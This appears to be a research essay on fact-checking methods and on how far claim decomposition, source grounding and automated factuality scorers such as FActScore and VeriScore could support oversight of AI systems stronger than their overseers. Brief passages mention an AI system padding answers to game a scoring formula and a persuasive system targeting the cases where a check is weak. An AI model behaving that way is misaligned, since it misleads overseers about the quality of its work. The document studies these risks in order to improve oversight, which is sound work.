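# Claim decomposition, source grounding and claim selection: which fact-checking methods carry over to the oversight of stronger AI systems

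## What do fact-checkers do, and what would it mean to oversee AI the same way?

Fact-checking is the work of establishing whether statements are true. It began in journalism, where newspapers, magazines and book publishers employ people to check a text before it goes to print. Over the past twenty years, independent organisations such as PolitiFact in the United States and Full Fact in Britain have also checked statements that politicians, newspapers and social media users have already made in public. Computer scientists have built software that does parts of this work, and many of them now use it to check text written by AI systems. Some researchers also hope that fact-checking methods will help people supervise AI systems more capable than they are. Whether the methods will help depends on how they work and on which of a fact-checker's assumptions no longer hold when supervising such a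 system.

### The working order

For *Show Me the Work*, Warren, Shklovski and Augenstein (2025) interviewed ten fact-checking professionals from five continents and described a four-step process: choosing claims, searching for evidence, deciding on a verdict and writing it up. *A Survey on Automated Fact-Checking* (Guo, Schlichtkrull and Vlachos, 2021) describes nearly the same order for automated systems. Neither lists a separate step for restating the claim so that it stands alone, which every checker has to do before searching.

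Fact-checkers first choose which claims to check, because checking is slow. A single claim can take from several hours to days, according to Guo and colleagues. Full Fact (2025) explains that its staff can check only a tiny fraction of what politicians and the media say, and that they favour claims that come from a prominent speaker, keep recurring or could do harm. Researchers call a claim check-worthy if it can be checked and matters enough to justify the effort. Many sentences cannot be checked. Nobody can collect evidence for "I woke up at 7 am today", one of the examples Guo and colleagues give, and "cubist art is beautiful" is a matter of taste. Other sentences only look checkable because they seem specific. *ContextClaim* (Li, Panchendrarajan and Zubiaga, 2026) cites the remark that Phineas and Ferb, who are fictional characters, would have made the vaccine by now.

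*Decontextualization* (Choi, Palomaki and colleagues, 2021) defines this restating as rewriting a sentence so that a reader can interpret it out of context, without changing its meaning. *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (Metropolitansky and Larson, 2025) shows how missing context can lead to a wrong verdict. Its example is a sentence about a podcast episode on electric vehicles, in which the host's free-market views clashed with John Smith's support for government regulations. The extracted claim "John Smith supports government regulations" reads well by itself, but a checker who searches for it may find Smith opposing regulation of healthcare and mark the claim false, even though the source sentence is accurate. The paper concludes that missing context matters only where adding it would change the verdict. A sentence about "the court" that halted the Florida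 recount and so helped secure Bush's presidency needs no clarification, because only one court fits.

Software usually goes further and splits each sentence into atomic claims, short statements that each carry one piece of information and can be true or false independently. "California and New York implemented a plastic bag ban" becomes two claims, one per state. Splitting a text this way, finding evidence for each claim, judging each and combining the judgments is called decompose-then-verify, and scoring systems such as FActScore use it. Human checkers tend to focus instead on the point the speaker was making. Full Fact's *How we fact check* says its staff examine the assumption behind a claim as well as the evidence, since a correct figure can support a misleading argument.

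Fact-checkers then look for evidence. Full Fact's staff ask the person who made the claim for a source, look for their own, and aim for at least two on the central point. They would rather link to a data table than to a press release about it. A Polish fact-checker told Warren and colleagues that for migration statistics he goes to the migration officials and does not cite one media outlet quoting another. Members of the International Fact-Checking Network (IFCN) promise, in IFCN's *The commitments of the Code of Principles*, to give their sources in enough detail for readers to repeat the work. Source grounding applies the same requirement to an AI system. Each claim the system makes has to point to a source, quotation or record that someone can open and compare with the claim.

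Reaching a verdict can take judgment. In a 2020 presidential debate, Donald Trump said that he had brought back 700,000 manufacturing jobs and that Obama and Biden had brought back nothing. PolitiFact, in a check that Guo and colleagues reproduce, found a gain of about 450,000 under Trump before the pandemic and, counting from the start of the recovery, 916,000 under Obama. It rated the claim false. The employment figures already existed, but someone still had to decide where to start counting. The Journal's *FactCheck*, an Irish service, rates a claim "unproven" if it is possible but the evidence can neither support nor refute it.

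Checkers who work inside a publication are stricter with such claims. According to *Human and technological infrastructures of fact-checking* (2022), they check every line of a story before publication and change or remove whatever is vague or lacks a proper source. Their job is closer to that of someone overseeing an AI system, who also has to accept or reject a text before anyone acts on it.

### Supervising a system that can do more than its supervisor

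In this field, an overseer is the person, or the weaker but trusted system, that must decide whether to accept an AI system's output. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun et al., 2022) gave the usual definition of scalable oversight as the problem of supervising systems that may outperform their supervisors at most of the skills a task requires. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) has a version in which the overseers may be AI systems less capable than the ones they watch. Nobody has verified that those overseers are aligned, which the report lists as a research gap.

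The term also has an older sense, which is the problem of making good use of limited human attention. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, trace it to a 2016 paper by Dario Amodei and others. An overseer may face more output than anyone can read, or output that nobody can understand however long they study it. Bodkin and colleagues expect the quantity to overwhelm human oversight long before AI systems produce work beyond expert understanding. They quote an OpenAI researcher, Daniel Selsam, who says that he barely looks at raw code anymore. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), all at Google DeepMind when they did the work, use the name "amplified oversight" in *Human-AI Complementarity* for the supervision of stronger systems, to distinguish it from the problem of quantity. They chose fact-checking sentences written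 by an AI system as their test case, partly because people already find it difficult.

The usual reason for thinking that people can check work they could not have done is that a part can be much easier to check than the whole is to produce. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, give the example of a conference organiser who receives a long schedule from a language model and is told that it has no conflicts. The organiser may be unable to draw up such a schedule but can still check whether a particular speaker has to be in two rooms at ten o'clock. Marro, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension*, make the same point about a fifty-page proof. A reader may be unable to certify the whole proof but can often decide whether one suspect step follows from the step before, provided someone has pointed it out. (In debate,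 another proposal for scalable oversight, a rival AI system points out the step.) A confirmed error shows that the answer is wrong, but failing to find one does not show that the answer is right.

Checking an output is not always easier than producing it. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) gives an example from the mathematics of networks. Anyone can produce two networks that differ in structure by giving one of them an extra link, but confirming that two arbitrary networks differ can be far harder when both have the same number of points and links. *Ascertaining Learning* (2026), on mathematics teaching at universities, makes the broader point that oversight takes less effort than production only where an easy, bounded check happens to exist. Deciding whether an exponential or a logistic curve is the right model of some growth process takes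 about as much competence as building the model did, and perhaps more, since a plausible mistake is harder to catch than to avoid. Oversight therefore depends heavily on which parts of an output are easy to check, and on whether those are the parts that matter.

### What ordinary fact-checking relies on

Fact-checkers rely on the truth already being recorded somewhere, such as in a table of statistics, a court file or a transcript, and on being able to understand the record once they find it. Most automated systems build in the first assumption. Guo and colleagues observe that the designers of these systems suppose that a trusted source exists, count whatever it contains as evidence, and treat a claim as true if it agrees with that evidence.

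Journalists sometimes lack direct evidence about a claim or the expertise to judge it. *Missing Counter-Evidence Renders NLP Fact-Checking Unrealistic for Misinformation* (2022) gives the example of the claim that COVID-19 vaccines will kill sharks. No document proves that they won't, so professionals refute the claim by tracing it to its source and attacking the assumptions behind it. When checkers can't judge a figure themselves, they ask an expert, which works only if such an expert exists. A Ukrainian journalist told Warren and colleagues that she had asked environmental experts whether a number was realistic.

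With a stronger AI system, either condition can fail. The only record of a new experimental result may be in the files of the system that produced it. Or the record may be complete and public but consist of a proof or program that no available person can follow. Marro and colleagues describe a "post-comprehension regime", in which people can no longer do one or more of the things that testing an AI system has always required, such as confirming that a reference answer is correct or evaluating an answer as a whole. If people can do neither, the overseer has no trustworthy record to compare the output with and no way to judge the output directly.

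### An invented report

The following example is invented. A hospital has a chatbot that nurses consult about drug doses, and it asks an AI system to make the chatbot more accurate. The system spends a week running experiments and hands in a report of four sentences:

- (a) A published study, which the report cites, found that chatbots of this kind give a wrong dose in 8% of answers.
- (b) In our own test of 2,000 questions, the chatbot retrained with our method gave a wrong dose in 3% of answers.
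- (c) The improvement came from teaching the chatbot to convert units before calculating.
- (d) The method is safe to deploy on the hospital's wards.

Claim (a) needs ordinary fact-checking. The overseer opens the study, finds the 8% and checks what it is a percentage of. The last step matters because people can mistake what a figure counts. Full Fact's staff have seen well over fifty instances of people confusing the number of patients on National Health Service waiting lists with the number of cases. Similarly, the study might have counted every kind of error, including misspelt drug names. The citation would then be genuine and the figure correct, but the study would not support the claim.

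The 3% in claim (b) appears in no published source, so an overseer has only the records the system made: the questions, the chatbot's answers, the scoring program and its log. The overseer can count whether 60 of the 2,000 answers are marked wrong, trace the figure to the run it came from (its provenance), or repeat the test. *Trust, but verify, audit and attribute* (2026) proposes a framework for checks of this sort on AI-produced research. These checks show whether the files match the claims and whether the tools computed correctly, but whether a model describes the real system has to be tested against data. In the hospital's case, the log might match the report exactly even if half of the test questions had also been in the training material. The 3% would then be weak evidence of how the chatbot handles questions it has never seen.

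A cause, such as the one in claim (c), does not appear in any log. The claim implies that the error rate would have stayed higher without the lesson on units, so it concerns a training run that may never have taken place. The Journal declines to check counterfactual claims, but an overseer can order the missing run, keeping everything the same except the lesson on units. Somebody must then judge whether the two runs differed in any other way, and there may be no easy way to check that.

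Claim (d) first needs restating, because "safe" is too vague until someone specifies which drugs, which wards and how many wrong doses per thousand answers. Even then, it is a prediction about events that have not happened yet. The Journal will not check predictions, and neither will FactCheckNI in Northern Ireland, according to its *FAQ*. The hospital, however, must decide whether to deploy the method. Before deciding, it can examine the forecast's premises, such as whether the 2,000 questions resemble the ones nurses ask, and hold a limited trial.

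An overseer may understand a later case better than an earlier one. For example, (b) might be harder to check than (c) if the scoring program were 40,000 lines long.

### When a method carries over

A fact-checking method carries over to the oversight of stronger AI systems if it makes an overseer less likely to accept a false claim, even when the overseer could not have written the output. The comparison is with the same overseer reading the same output without the method. The test is demanding because an overseer who could not have done the work has only the output and the results of the checks to go on. A pharmacist who could have run the hospital's experiments, by contrast, has some idea of what the report should contain and may notice what it leaves out.

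An overseer who rejects everything never accepts a false claim, so a measure of oversight also has to count how often true claims are accepted. Suppose that overseers who only read reports accept 40 of every 100 false claims and 90 of every 100 true ones. A method that lowers the first number to 20 and the second only to 85 is clearly worth having. If the second number falls to 30 instead, the method has mostly taught overseers to reject claims. Zhang and colleagues define a certified review by both a maximum chance of accepting a false claim and a minimum chance of accepting a true one. They also require the maximum to hold whatever strategy the AI system follows. This is stricter than requiring a low average rate of accepting false claims, because a system trying to persuade its overseer could target the cases in which the check is weak.

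To apply the test, an experimenter has to know which claims were false, which the overseer of a stronger system does not know. Bowman and colleagues get round this with sandwiching, a method the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra proposed in 2021. The experimenter picks a task at which an AI model is more capable than ordinary participants but less capable than experts. The participants work with the model without help from the experts, who only mark the outcome at the end. In Cotra's illustration, people with no medical training try to get sound medical advice from a language model without asking a clinician or opening a medical text. For the hospital's report, the participants would know no pharmacology, and pharmacists would mark the claims the participants accepted. The design needs experts who are more capable than the model, so its results are only indirect evidence about a system that has overtaken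 every expert.

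## How is a long answer broken into claims and scored?

A long answer from an AI system often mixes correct and incorrect statements, sometimes within one sentence. *FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) found that 40% of the sentences in biographies written by ChatGPT mixed supported and unsupported information. From a single verdict on the whole answer, a reader would learn little about which parts to trust. Decompose-then-verify methods split the answer into claims, give a verdict on each one, and then usually score the whole answer.

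### An answer about Marie Curie

In this invented example, someone asks a chatbot who Marie Curie was and gets four sentences back:

> Marie Curie was born in Warsaw in 1867. She won the Nobel Prize in Physics in 1903 and the one in Chemistry in 1912. Her notebooks are like letters from a braver age. Her success persuaded the university to take women scientists seriously.

The software first splits the answer into claims, usually by giving a language model one sentence at a time. The first sentence yields a claim about the place of birth and another about the year, and the second yields one claim for each prize. The third is a simile with nothing to look up, although some software extracts a claim from it anyway. The last sentence yields a single claim, that Curie's success led the university to take women scientists seriously. This claim is hard to split further because both parts could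 be true without the first having caused the second.

Each claim then has to make sense without the rest of the answer. "She won the Nobel Prize in Physics in 1903" is a poor search query until Curie's name replaces the pronoun. The phrase "the university" is harder to replace because the answer never names one. A language model that has learned where Curie taught can fill in the University of Paris, which is a reasonable guess but adds information that isn't in the answer.

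Next, the software looks for evidence, either in a fixed source such as Wikipedia or by using each claim as a search query. A verifier, usually another language model, compares each claim with the evidence. Here the evidence supports the place of birth, the year of birth and the physics prize. It contradicts the date of the chemistry prize, which Curie won in 1911. The claim about the university is inconclusive, meaning that the evidence neither supports nor contradicts it. The search finds that she was the first woman to become a professor at the University of Paris, but finds nothing about her success changing anyone's mind.

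Finally, the software combines the verdicts. The evidence supports three of the five claims, so the answer's factual precision is 60%. If the software had also extracted the simile, precision would have been three out of six, or 50%. The score therefore depends on how the software splits the text as well as on the text's accuracy.

### FActScore and the cost of human checking

This way of scoring long answers goes back to FActScore. Take an answer *y*, the list *A* of atomic claims in it, and a source *C* that the user trusts. The answer's score is

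*f(y)* = (number of claims in *A* that *C* supports) / (number of claims in *A*)

A model's FActScore is the average of *f(y)* over the prompts it answers, excluding any it declines. The definition assumes that nobody could dispute whether *C* supports a claim, that every claim matters equally, and that *C* doesn't contradict itself. Min and colleagues chose biographies as the task and Wikipedia as the source because these assumptions hold reasonably well there.

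The score measures whether one source supports each claim, which is not quite the same as whether the claim is true. The researchers examined 30 claims that had failed the check, all from PerplexityAI, a chatbot with a search engine. In seven cases, they had to read a whole Wikipedia page to find the problem, often because the page did not mention something it should have mentioned if it were true. One such claim was that the actor Kang Ji-hwan had donated to charities.

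For the main study, the researchers asked three systems for biographies of 183 people. Freelancers corrected a draft list of atomic claims for each biography, and other freelancers checked the claims against Wikipedia. InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model, scored 42.5%, ChatGPT 58.3% and PerplexityAI 71.5%. ChatGPT's score fell from 80% to 16% as the people became more obscure. In *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs*, Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) scored biographies by five later models, which have also been superseded, and found between 65% and 79% of the claims correct. They used a language model to grade the claims and left out subjective ones, so the two sets of scores are only roughly comparable.

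A biography contained 26 to 41 claims on average, and checking them all by hand cost about $4. Checking the 6,500 texts that Min and colleagues wanted to score would have cost $26,000. They instead built an automatic estimator that finds relevant Wikipedia passages and has a language model judge each claim true or false. With the best version of the estimator for each system, the estimated score was within two percentage points of the human score.

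This describes average scores, in which claims wrongly passed and claims wrongly failed cancel out. A verifier that labelled claims at random would give every system a score of 50%, which is only 7.5 points from InstructGPT's true score and 8.3 from ChatGPT's. Min and colleagues found that ChatGPT, used as the verifier, judged single claims better than a smaller model did, yet often estimated the overall score less accurately, because most of its mistakes were passing claims that Wikipedia did not support. An accurate average may be enough for a developer ranking twelve models, but an overseer who has to act on a particular claim needs the verdict on that claim to be right.

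FActScore also does not measure what an answer leaves out. Min and colleagues give the example of an accurate biography of Mary I of England that mentions that she was excluded from the line of succession but not how she returned to it and became queen.

### Extracting only what can be checked

FActScore's software extracts claims from everything in an answer, which does little harm in a biography. Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024) argued in *VERISCORE* that this does a lot of harm elsewhere. Answers to ordinary questions contain advice, opinions, hypothetical cases and comparisons, for which a search engine will find no support. For example, an answer that explains a plant pigment by comparing it to a superhero's cape would lose marks for the comparison.

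The same criticism applies to SAFE, a successor to FActScore that uses Google Search. According to Song and colleagues, SAFE reuses FActScore's extraction prompt almost unchanged. It then has a model rewrite each claim to remove vague references, and filters out claims that aren't relevant enough to check. When they ran the extraction steps on five texts, the relevance check discarded 11% of 211 claims, but more than half of the discarded claims were relevant. SAFE also produced claims such as "3.2 is a number".

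VeriScore extracts only verifiable claims. A verifiable claim describes a single event or state, with the details, such as time and place, needed to identify it. The extracting model works on one sentence at a time but also sees the question, up to three sentences before and one after, so it can replace pronouns with what they refer to. VeriScore found 2.31 claims per sentence when models continued passages from non-fiction books and 0.03 per sentence when they wrote short stories. Three raters compared its claims with SAFE's for 120 texts and preferred VeriScore's in 93% of their judgments.

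Dropping unverifiable sentences is sensible when measuring a model's accuracy, but an overseer has to be more careful, because a dropped sentence may still influence a decision. In the hospital's report, the claim that the new method is safe to deploy could easily be dropped because it is vague and partly a prediction. The report might then get an excellent score even though nobody has examined the claim the hospital most needs to examine.

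### Counting what is there and what is missing

A model could get a perfect FActScore by stating one safe fact and stopping. VeriScore therefore combines precision with a rough measure of recall, using a formula called F1@K that Song and colleagues took from SAFE. Let |*C*| be the number of claims extracted from an answer, *S* the number that the evidence supports, and *K* the number of supported claims that an answer needs for full marks on recall. Then

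*P* = *S* / |*C*|

*R* = min(*S* / *K*, 1)

F1@K = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*)

If *S* is zero, so is the score. (The formula for *S* printed in the paper divides by |*C*|, which makes *S* a fraction, but the text calls it a number of claims and the other formulas only work if it is one.)

Suppose an answer contains 20 claims, the evidence supports 15 of them, and *K* is 25. Precision is 15/20, or 0.75. Recall is 15/25, or 0.60. F1@K is 2 × 0.75 × 0.60 / 1.35, or about 0.67.

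*K* is the median number of claims in all the models' answers to the same kind of question. Recall therefore measures whether an answer contains about as many supported claims as other models' answers contain claims, not whether it covers what matters. If the other models had written shorter answers and *K* had been 15, the same answer would have scored 0.86. Song and colleagues acknowledge that the formula favours long answers. One version of GPT-3.5 averaged 43.5 across six kinds of task, compared with 56.0 for an earlier version, largely because the newer version wrote about half as many sentences. A system can also exploit the formula by padding its answers with trivial facts, which the next section discusses.

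### Claims that search cannot settle

Before automating the verdicts, Song and colleagues had three annotators judge 320 claims from language models' answers, using up to ten Google results for each claim. The claims came from tasks including history questions, requests for simple explanations, biographies and everyday conversations with chatbots. An annotator marked a claim as supported only if the results supported every part of it and contradicted none. If the results neither supported nor contradicted some part, or did both, the annotator marked the claim as inconclusive.

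The annotators found 176 claims supported (55%), 9 contradicted (2.8%) and 135 inconclusive (about 42%). They agreed completely on 82% of the 50 claims that all three judged, so carelessness is unlikely to explain the result. The claims were ordinary ones made by 2024 chatbots, and the annotators could settle fewer than six in ten by searching the web.

Some claims were inconclusive partly because the annotators saw only the short extracts that Google displays. To find out how much this mattered, the researchers investigated 15 of the inconclusive claims more thoroughly. Reading a full page confirmed one, a claim about a software framework. Further searching turned up weak evidence against another, about the chemistry of batteries. Two were too vague to check, such as one about an unnamed group of archaeologists who found Roman weapons one summer afternoon. The remaining 11 stayed unsettled.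 The sample is small, but it suggests that more thorough checking would settle only a minority of these claims.

Many of the unsettled claims assert a connection between facts. Song and colleagues discuss a sentence saying that a karate championship "solidified" Chuck Norris's reputation as a martial artist. A search can confirm the victory and the reputation without establishing that the victory solidified the reputation. Other claims, such as the claim that Germany is keeping its competitive edge, sum up more than any single page records. The longest claims tend to be of these two kinds, and shortening them removes the part that needed checking. The Curie answer's remark about the university fails for the same reason.

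Because contradicted claims were rare, Song and colleagues merged them with the inconclusive ones as "unsupported" in all their later experiments. In their sample, the label would have covered 144 claims, only nine of which the search results contradicted. This is convenient for scoring but unhelpful for oversight. The overseer should correct a contradicted claim, like the 1912 date, or ask why the system got it wrong. If a claim is inconclusive, the overseer needs more evidence or has to decide without it. When a report marks both "unsupported", the overseer can't tell which response is needed, and a reader who takes the word to mean "false" will think the system far less accurate than the evidence shows.

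### What counts as a good extraction

Later steps cannot repair a bad list of claims. If the splitting model changes a claim, the verifier checks a claim that isn't in the answer. *DecMetrics* (Huang, 2025) describes how this could hide an error: a biography gives the wrong birth date for the actor Lanny Flaherty, the splitting model writes down the right date instead, and the verifier passes it. In the Curie answer, a splitting model that changed 1912 to 1911 would raise the score from 60% to 80%.

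Metropolitansky and Larson judged extractions by three criteria. The claims must not lack context that would change the verdict, they must follow from the text (entailment), and they must capture its verifiable content and leave out the rest (coverage). Coverage applies to pieces of information within a sentence. For example, a good extraction from "The iconic American flag has 50 stars and 13 stripes" includes the numbers of stars and stripes but leaves out "iconic".

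They chose not to require claims to be atomic. They argue that splitting has no natural stopping point, since even the claim that California banned plastic bags can be divided until one of the pieces is "California exists". Huang's measures use a related idea, giving a higher score to a list with many claims that don't overlap, because otherwise a model could score well by returning the original text. Whether finer splitting makes the final verdicts more accurate is a separate question.

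Metropolitansky and Larson built an extractor called Claimify around their criteria. It first has a language model decide whether a sentence contains anything verifiable and rewrite it to keep only that part. It then checks for ambiguity. A sentence saying that AI has advanced renewable energy and sustainable agriculture at Company A and Company B could mean that both companies did both things or that each did one. If the surrounding text doesn't make clear which reading is right, Claimify sets the whole sentence aside. This happened to at most 5.4% of sentences with any of the models they tried. Claimify might well set aside the sentence about "the university" in the Curie answer too. It splits the remaining sentences into claims and puts any context it has inferred in square brackets, so that readers can see what didn't come from the text.

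Metropolitansky and Larson compared their own extractor, Claimify, with others on 396 answers from Microsoft's Copilot chatbot. For both Claimify and VeriScore, 99% of the claims followed from the text, but Claimify captured 88% of the verifiable pieces of information and VeriScore only 56%. The researchers used their own criteria and a single set of answers, and a language model identified most of the pieces. Still, the choice of criteria alone is unlikely to explain a gap this large.

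Missing context remained a problem even for Claimify. The researchers wrote a fuller version of each claim with all the available context and searched for evidence on both versions. In 6.5% to 7.5% of cases, depending on the search engine, the evidence supported the extracted claim but not the fuller one. Some of these cases may only show that support is harder to find for longer claims. Others would be false passes, in which the software accepts a claim because extraction removed the detail that made it wrong.

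Manual audits of simpler material are more encouraging. Two members of Bouchard and colleagues' team read 410 claims that Gemini 2.5 Flash had extracted from 15 answers about people, chemical elements, scientific laws, nerves and mountains. All but one were faithful to the answer, 13 needed surrounding text to make sense, and the model missed only three claims. These topics produce the short, factual sentences that suit extraction best. *VeriFastScore* (Rajendhran, Zadeh and colleagues, 2025) reports an audit of a different extractor, discussed below, which invented none of the 401 claims checked but missed claims in 29% of the 21 answers.

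Extractors now seem to omit claims more often than they invent them. Omission is the more dangerous mistake for an overseer. An invented claim may cause a false alarm, which someone can investigate, but an omitted claim is never checked and passes unnoticed with the rest of the answer.

### Faster and finer evaluators

Checking every claim separately is slow and can be expensive, even when software does it. Rajendhran and colleagues calculated that VeriScore needs about 60 calls to models and search engines for a 14-sentence answer and takes about 100 seconds. Song and colleagues paid $1,038 to evaluate 400 answers with OpenAI's models, about $2.60 each, and then trained smaller models to avoid the cost.

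VeriFastScore extracts and judges claims in one pass. It searches the web for each sentence of the answer, then gives the answer and all the search results to a small language model, which lists the claims with a verdict on each. This made it 6.6 times as fast as VeriScore. Its scores correlated with VeriScore's at 0.80 for single answers and 0.94 for the average scores of 12 language models. But it reproduced only 66% of VeriScore's claims with the same verdict, gave a different verdict on 18% and missed 15%. Since the researchers had trained it on VeriScore's output, these figures measure how well it imitates VeriScore, including VeriScore's mistakes. VeriFastScore also counts unsupported claims towards recall. In the earlier example, the five unsupported claims would raise the recall of the answer with 20 claims from 0.60 to 0.80.

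FaStFact saves time by searching less. According to *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026), a model first gives verdicts from memory on the claims it is almost certain about, with a confidence threshold of 0.995. The software searches the web only for the remaining claims, and it reads full pages instead of extracts. The verdicts from memory come with no source that an overseer could check.

*ElementCheck* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026) checks most sentences without splitting them. It maps the connections a sentence makes between people, places, dates and other things. If the map is small and all its parts are linked, the verifier checks the sentence as a whole. If the map has separate parts or a long chain of connections, the verifier checks each connection and searches again for evidence on any that remain unsettled. The researchers compared the method with VeriScore and FaStFact, running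 all three on GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024.

| Method | Model calls per answer | Searches per answer | Balanced accuracy, two verdicts | Balanced accuracy, three verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VeriScore | 45 | 34 | 74% | 52% |
| FaStFact | 23 | 5 | 65% | 48% |
| ElementCheck | 26 | 21 | 74% | 57% |

Balanced accuracy is the average of a method's accuracy on each type of verdict, so guessing would score 50% with two verdicts and 33% with three. The accuracy figures cover the 2,468 sentences on which all three methods gave a verdict. ElementCheck matched VeriScore on the simpler two-verdict task with far fewer calls. All three methods did much worse when they had to tell contradicted sentences from inconclusive ones, which the two-verdict task combines under one label.

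For oversight, which way a verifier errs matters more than its overall accuracy. In one of Wang and colleagues' experiments, GPT-4o mini checked each sentence once against ten search results. It gave the right verdict on 79% of sentences but caught only 16% of the unsupported ones. Most sentences were supported, so a verifier that passed nearly everything was usually right. Giving it twenty results, or text from full web pages, made it catch even fewer. Searching again for the unsettled parts raised the share of unsupported sentences it caught to 52%.

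The complete system caught 56% of unsupported sentences with GPT-4o mini and 80% with GPT-5.1, a larger model. But it accepted 67% of supported sentences with GPT-5.1, down from 87% with GPT-4o mini. An overseer who relied on the GPT-5.1 version would accept about 20% of unsupported sentences and reject about 33% of supported ones. The models in these experiments date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may do better.

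*EAVer* (2026), a more recent evaluator, is a small model that runs its own searches and was trained with the help of the much larger Claude Opus 4.8. On FaStFact's benchmark, its macro-F1, which averages performance over the different verdicts, was 74.1 out of 100. Claude Opus 4.8 reached 72.2 without searching. During training, large models evidently learn much of what such benchmarks test. That knowledge will not help them judge an experimental result that another AI system produced last week, so scores on these benchmarks probably overstate how well the same evaluators would check new work.

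## When does checking claim by claim give the wrong verdict?

Decompose-then-verify methods split a text into claims and assume the text is accurate if every claim is true. They can give the wrong verdict in two ways. First, splitting can produce claims that are harder to judge than the original or that change its meaning, so the method can reject accurate texts or accept inaccurate ones. Second, even if the text is split perfectly and every claim is true, it can still mislead, because readers also draw conclusions from its order, its emphasis and what it leaves out.

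### Does splitting help the verifier?

Hu, Long and Wang (2024) ran the same texts through a checking system with and without splitting them into claims, and reported the results in *Decomposition Dilemmas*. With splitting, the system searched for evidence on each claim and scored how well the evidence supported it, from 0 to 1. It accepted the text if the harmonic mean of the scores, which low scores pull down sharply, was above 0.5. Without splitting, it searched for evidence on the whole text and judged the text as a single unit. They tested three splitting methods, including FActScore's and VeriScore's, and three verifiers. Two of the verifiers, AlignScore and MiniCheck, are small models trained to judge whether a document supports a statement, and the third, GPT-4o mini, is a general language model. AlignScore was the weakest verifier and GPT-4o mini the strongest, though all three are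 now old.

On WICE, a set of statements from Wikipedia, FActScore's splitting raised AlignScore's balanced accuracy from 54.8% to 56.9% but lowered MiniCheck's from 80.0% to 71.1%. The table also gives the shares of supported and unsupported texts that each verifier accepted. In each pair, the first figure is without splitting and the second is with FActScore's splitting. The unsupported shares can be calculated from the accuracy and recall figures that Hu, Long and Wang report. FELM consists of short ChatGPT answers, and BINGCHAT consists of answers from Microsoft's Copilot that are about five times as long.

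| Texts | Verifier | Claims per text after splitting | Supported texts accepted | Unsupported texts accepted | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WICE | AlignScore | 3.9 | 47% → 48% | 37% → 34% | 54.8% → 56.9% |
| WICE | MiniCheck | 3.9 | 73% → 53% | 13% → 11% | 80.0% → 71.1% |
| FELM | MiniCheck | 8.7 | 38% → 81% | 25% → 68% | 56.8% → 56.3% |
| FELM | GPT-4o mini | 8.7 | 79% → 47% | 48% → 32% | 65.3% → 57.9% |
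| BINGCHAT | GPT-4o mini | 57.6 | 84% → 17% | 74% → 18% | 54.6% → 49.6% |

On WICE, splitting text into claims made MiniCheck reject many more supported statements but hardly any more unsupported ones. On FELM, it made MiniCheck far more lenient. Hu, Long and Wang count the FELM result as a large improvement because the F1 score for recognising supported answers rose from 48 to 68, but an overseer would be more concerned that false passes nearly tripled. On the long Copilot answers, GPT-4o mini accepted most answers without splitting and rejected most with it, and either way it distinguished the accurate ones little better than chance.

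A false claim can get through partly because of how the system combines scores. Suppose eight of an answer's nine claims score 1.0 and the ninth, which is false, scores 0.2. The harmonic mean is 9 / (8 + 5), or 0.69, so the answer passes. Requiring every claim to pass would catch the false claim, but it would also fail the answer whenever the verifier wrongly rejected a true one.

### What goes wrong in the split

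Hu, Long and Wang examined cases in which the verifier judged a text correctly as a whole but wrongly after it was split into claims. They found four kinds of error, including lost context and ambiguity. In one case of lost context, the original sentence said that France had cancelled the visas of 183 Pakistanis and deported 118 because Imran Khan had criticised President Macron's comments on Islam. The software extracted the cancellations and deportations but not the reason, so the verifier never checked it. An example of ambiguity is the claim "The bacterium was discovered in 1882", which came from a sentence about tuberculosis but doesn't name the bacterium.

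Over-splitting produces fragments that nobody needs to check. For example, a chatbot's answer about a Russian fighter aircraft began with a disclaimer, from which the software extracted "I am an AI language model." In the most dangerous cases, splitting changes the meaning. The splitting model was given the false statement that Ferdinand Marcos and José Rizal founded the World Bank and the International Monetary Fund, and it wrote four claims that they had not. All four are true, so even a good verifier would miss the falsehood in the original statement.

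FActScore's method tended to over-split, while VeriScore's tended to lose context. GPT-4o counted the errors, so the proportions are approximate. Having a model find these errors and redo the split raised GPT-4o mini's balanced accuracy on FELM with FActScore's method from 57.9% to 67.0%, slightly above the 65.3% it had reached without splitting.

Newer systems seem to make fewer serious errors of this kind. For *VetScore* (2026), a system that checks answers to veterinary questions, researchers read 120 randomly chosen passages and the claims extracted from them. They found problems in 11, mostly minor, and no invented or missing claims. Correcting the 11 changed their scores by 0.07 on average, or 0.006 averaged over all 120. The opposite mistake, splitting too little, still occurs. In *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026), a model trained specifically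 to split claims sometimes left a statement with several parts unsplit, and the verifier then accepted the whole statement on evidence for only some of them.

### How far to split

Hu, Long and Wang explain their mixed results as a trade-off between easier claims and added errors. Let *A*(*k*) be the verifier's accuracy on a text of complexity *k*. The original text has complexity *k*ₒ and the claims have a lower complexity *k*_d. Let *e* be the chance that one search returns misleading evidence, and *E* the combined error from splitting the text and searching many times. Then

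accuracy without splitting = *A*(*k*ₒ) × (1 − *e*)

accuracy with splitting = *A*(*k*_d) × (1 − *E*)

Suppose that *e* is 5% and *E* is 15%. If a weak verifier judges 60% of whole texts and 80% of single claims correctly, checking claim by claim raises its accuracy from 57% to 68%. For a strong verifier that judges 90% of whole texts and 93% of single claims correctly, accuracy falls from about 86% to 79%. These numbers are invented, and the researchers did not measure *E*, so the formula explains the pattern but does not predict whether checking claim by claim will help in a new case.

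To look for the balance, they joined sentences from the Copilot answers into 3,000 passages of one to nine sentences, and had GPT-4o split each passage into a set number of claims. At every length, results were best with no more claims than sentences. FActScore's splitting is much finer, and produced nearly four claims per WICE statement. The best claim size also depends on the verifier. *Optimizing Decomposition for Optimal Claim Verification* (2025) found that fixed splitting instructions often produce claims that are not the best size for the verifier. Its remedy is a small model that learns how far to split for a particular verifier.

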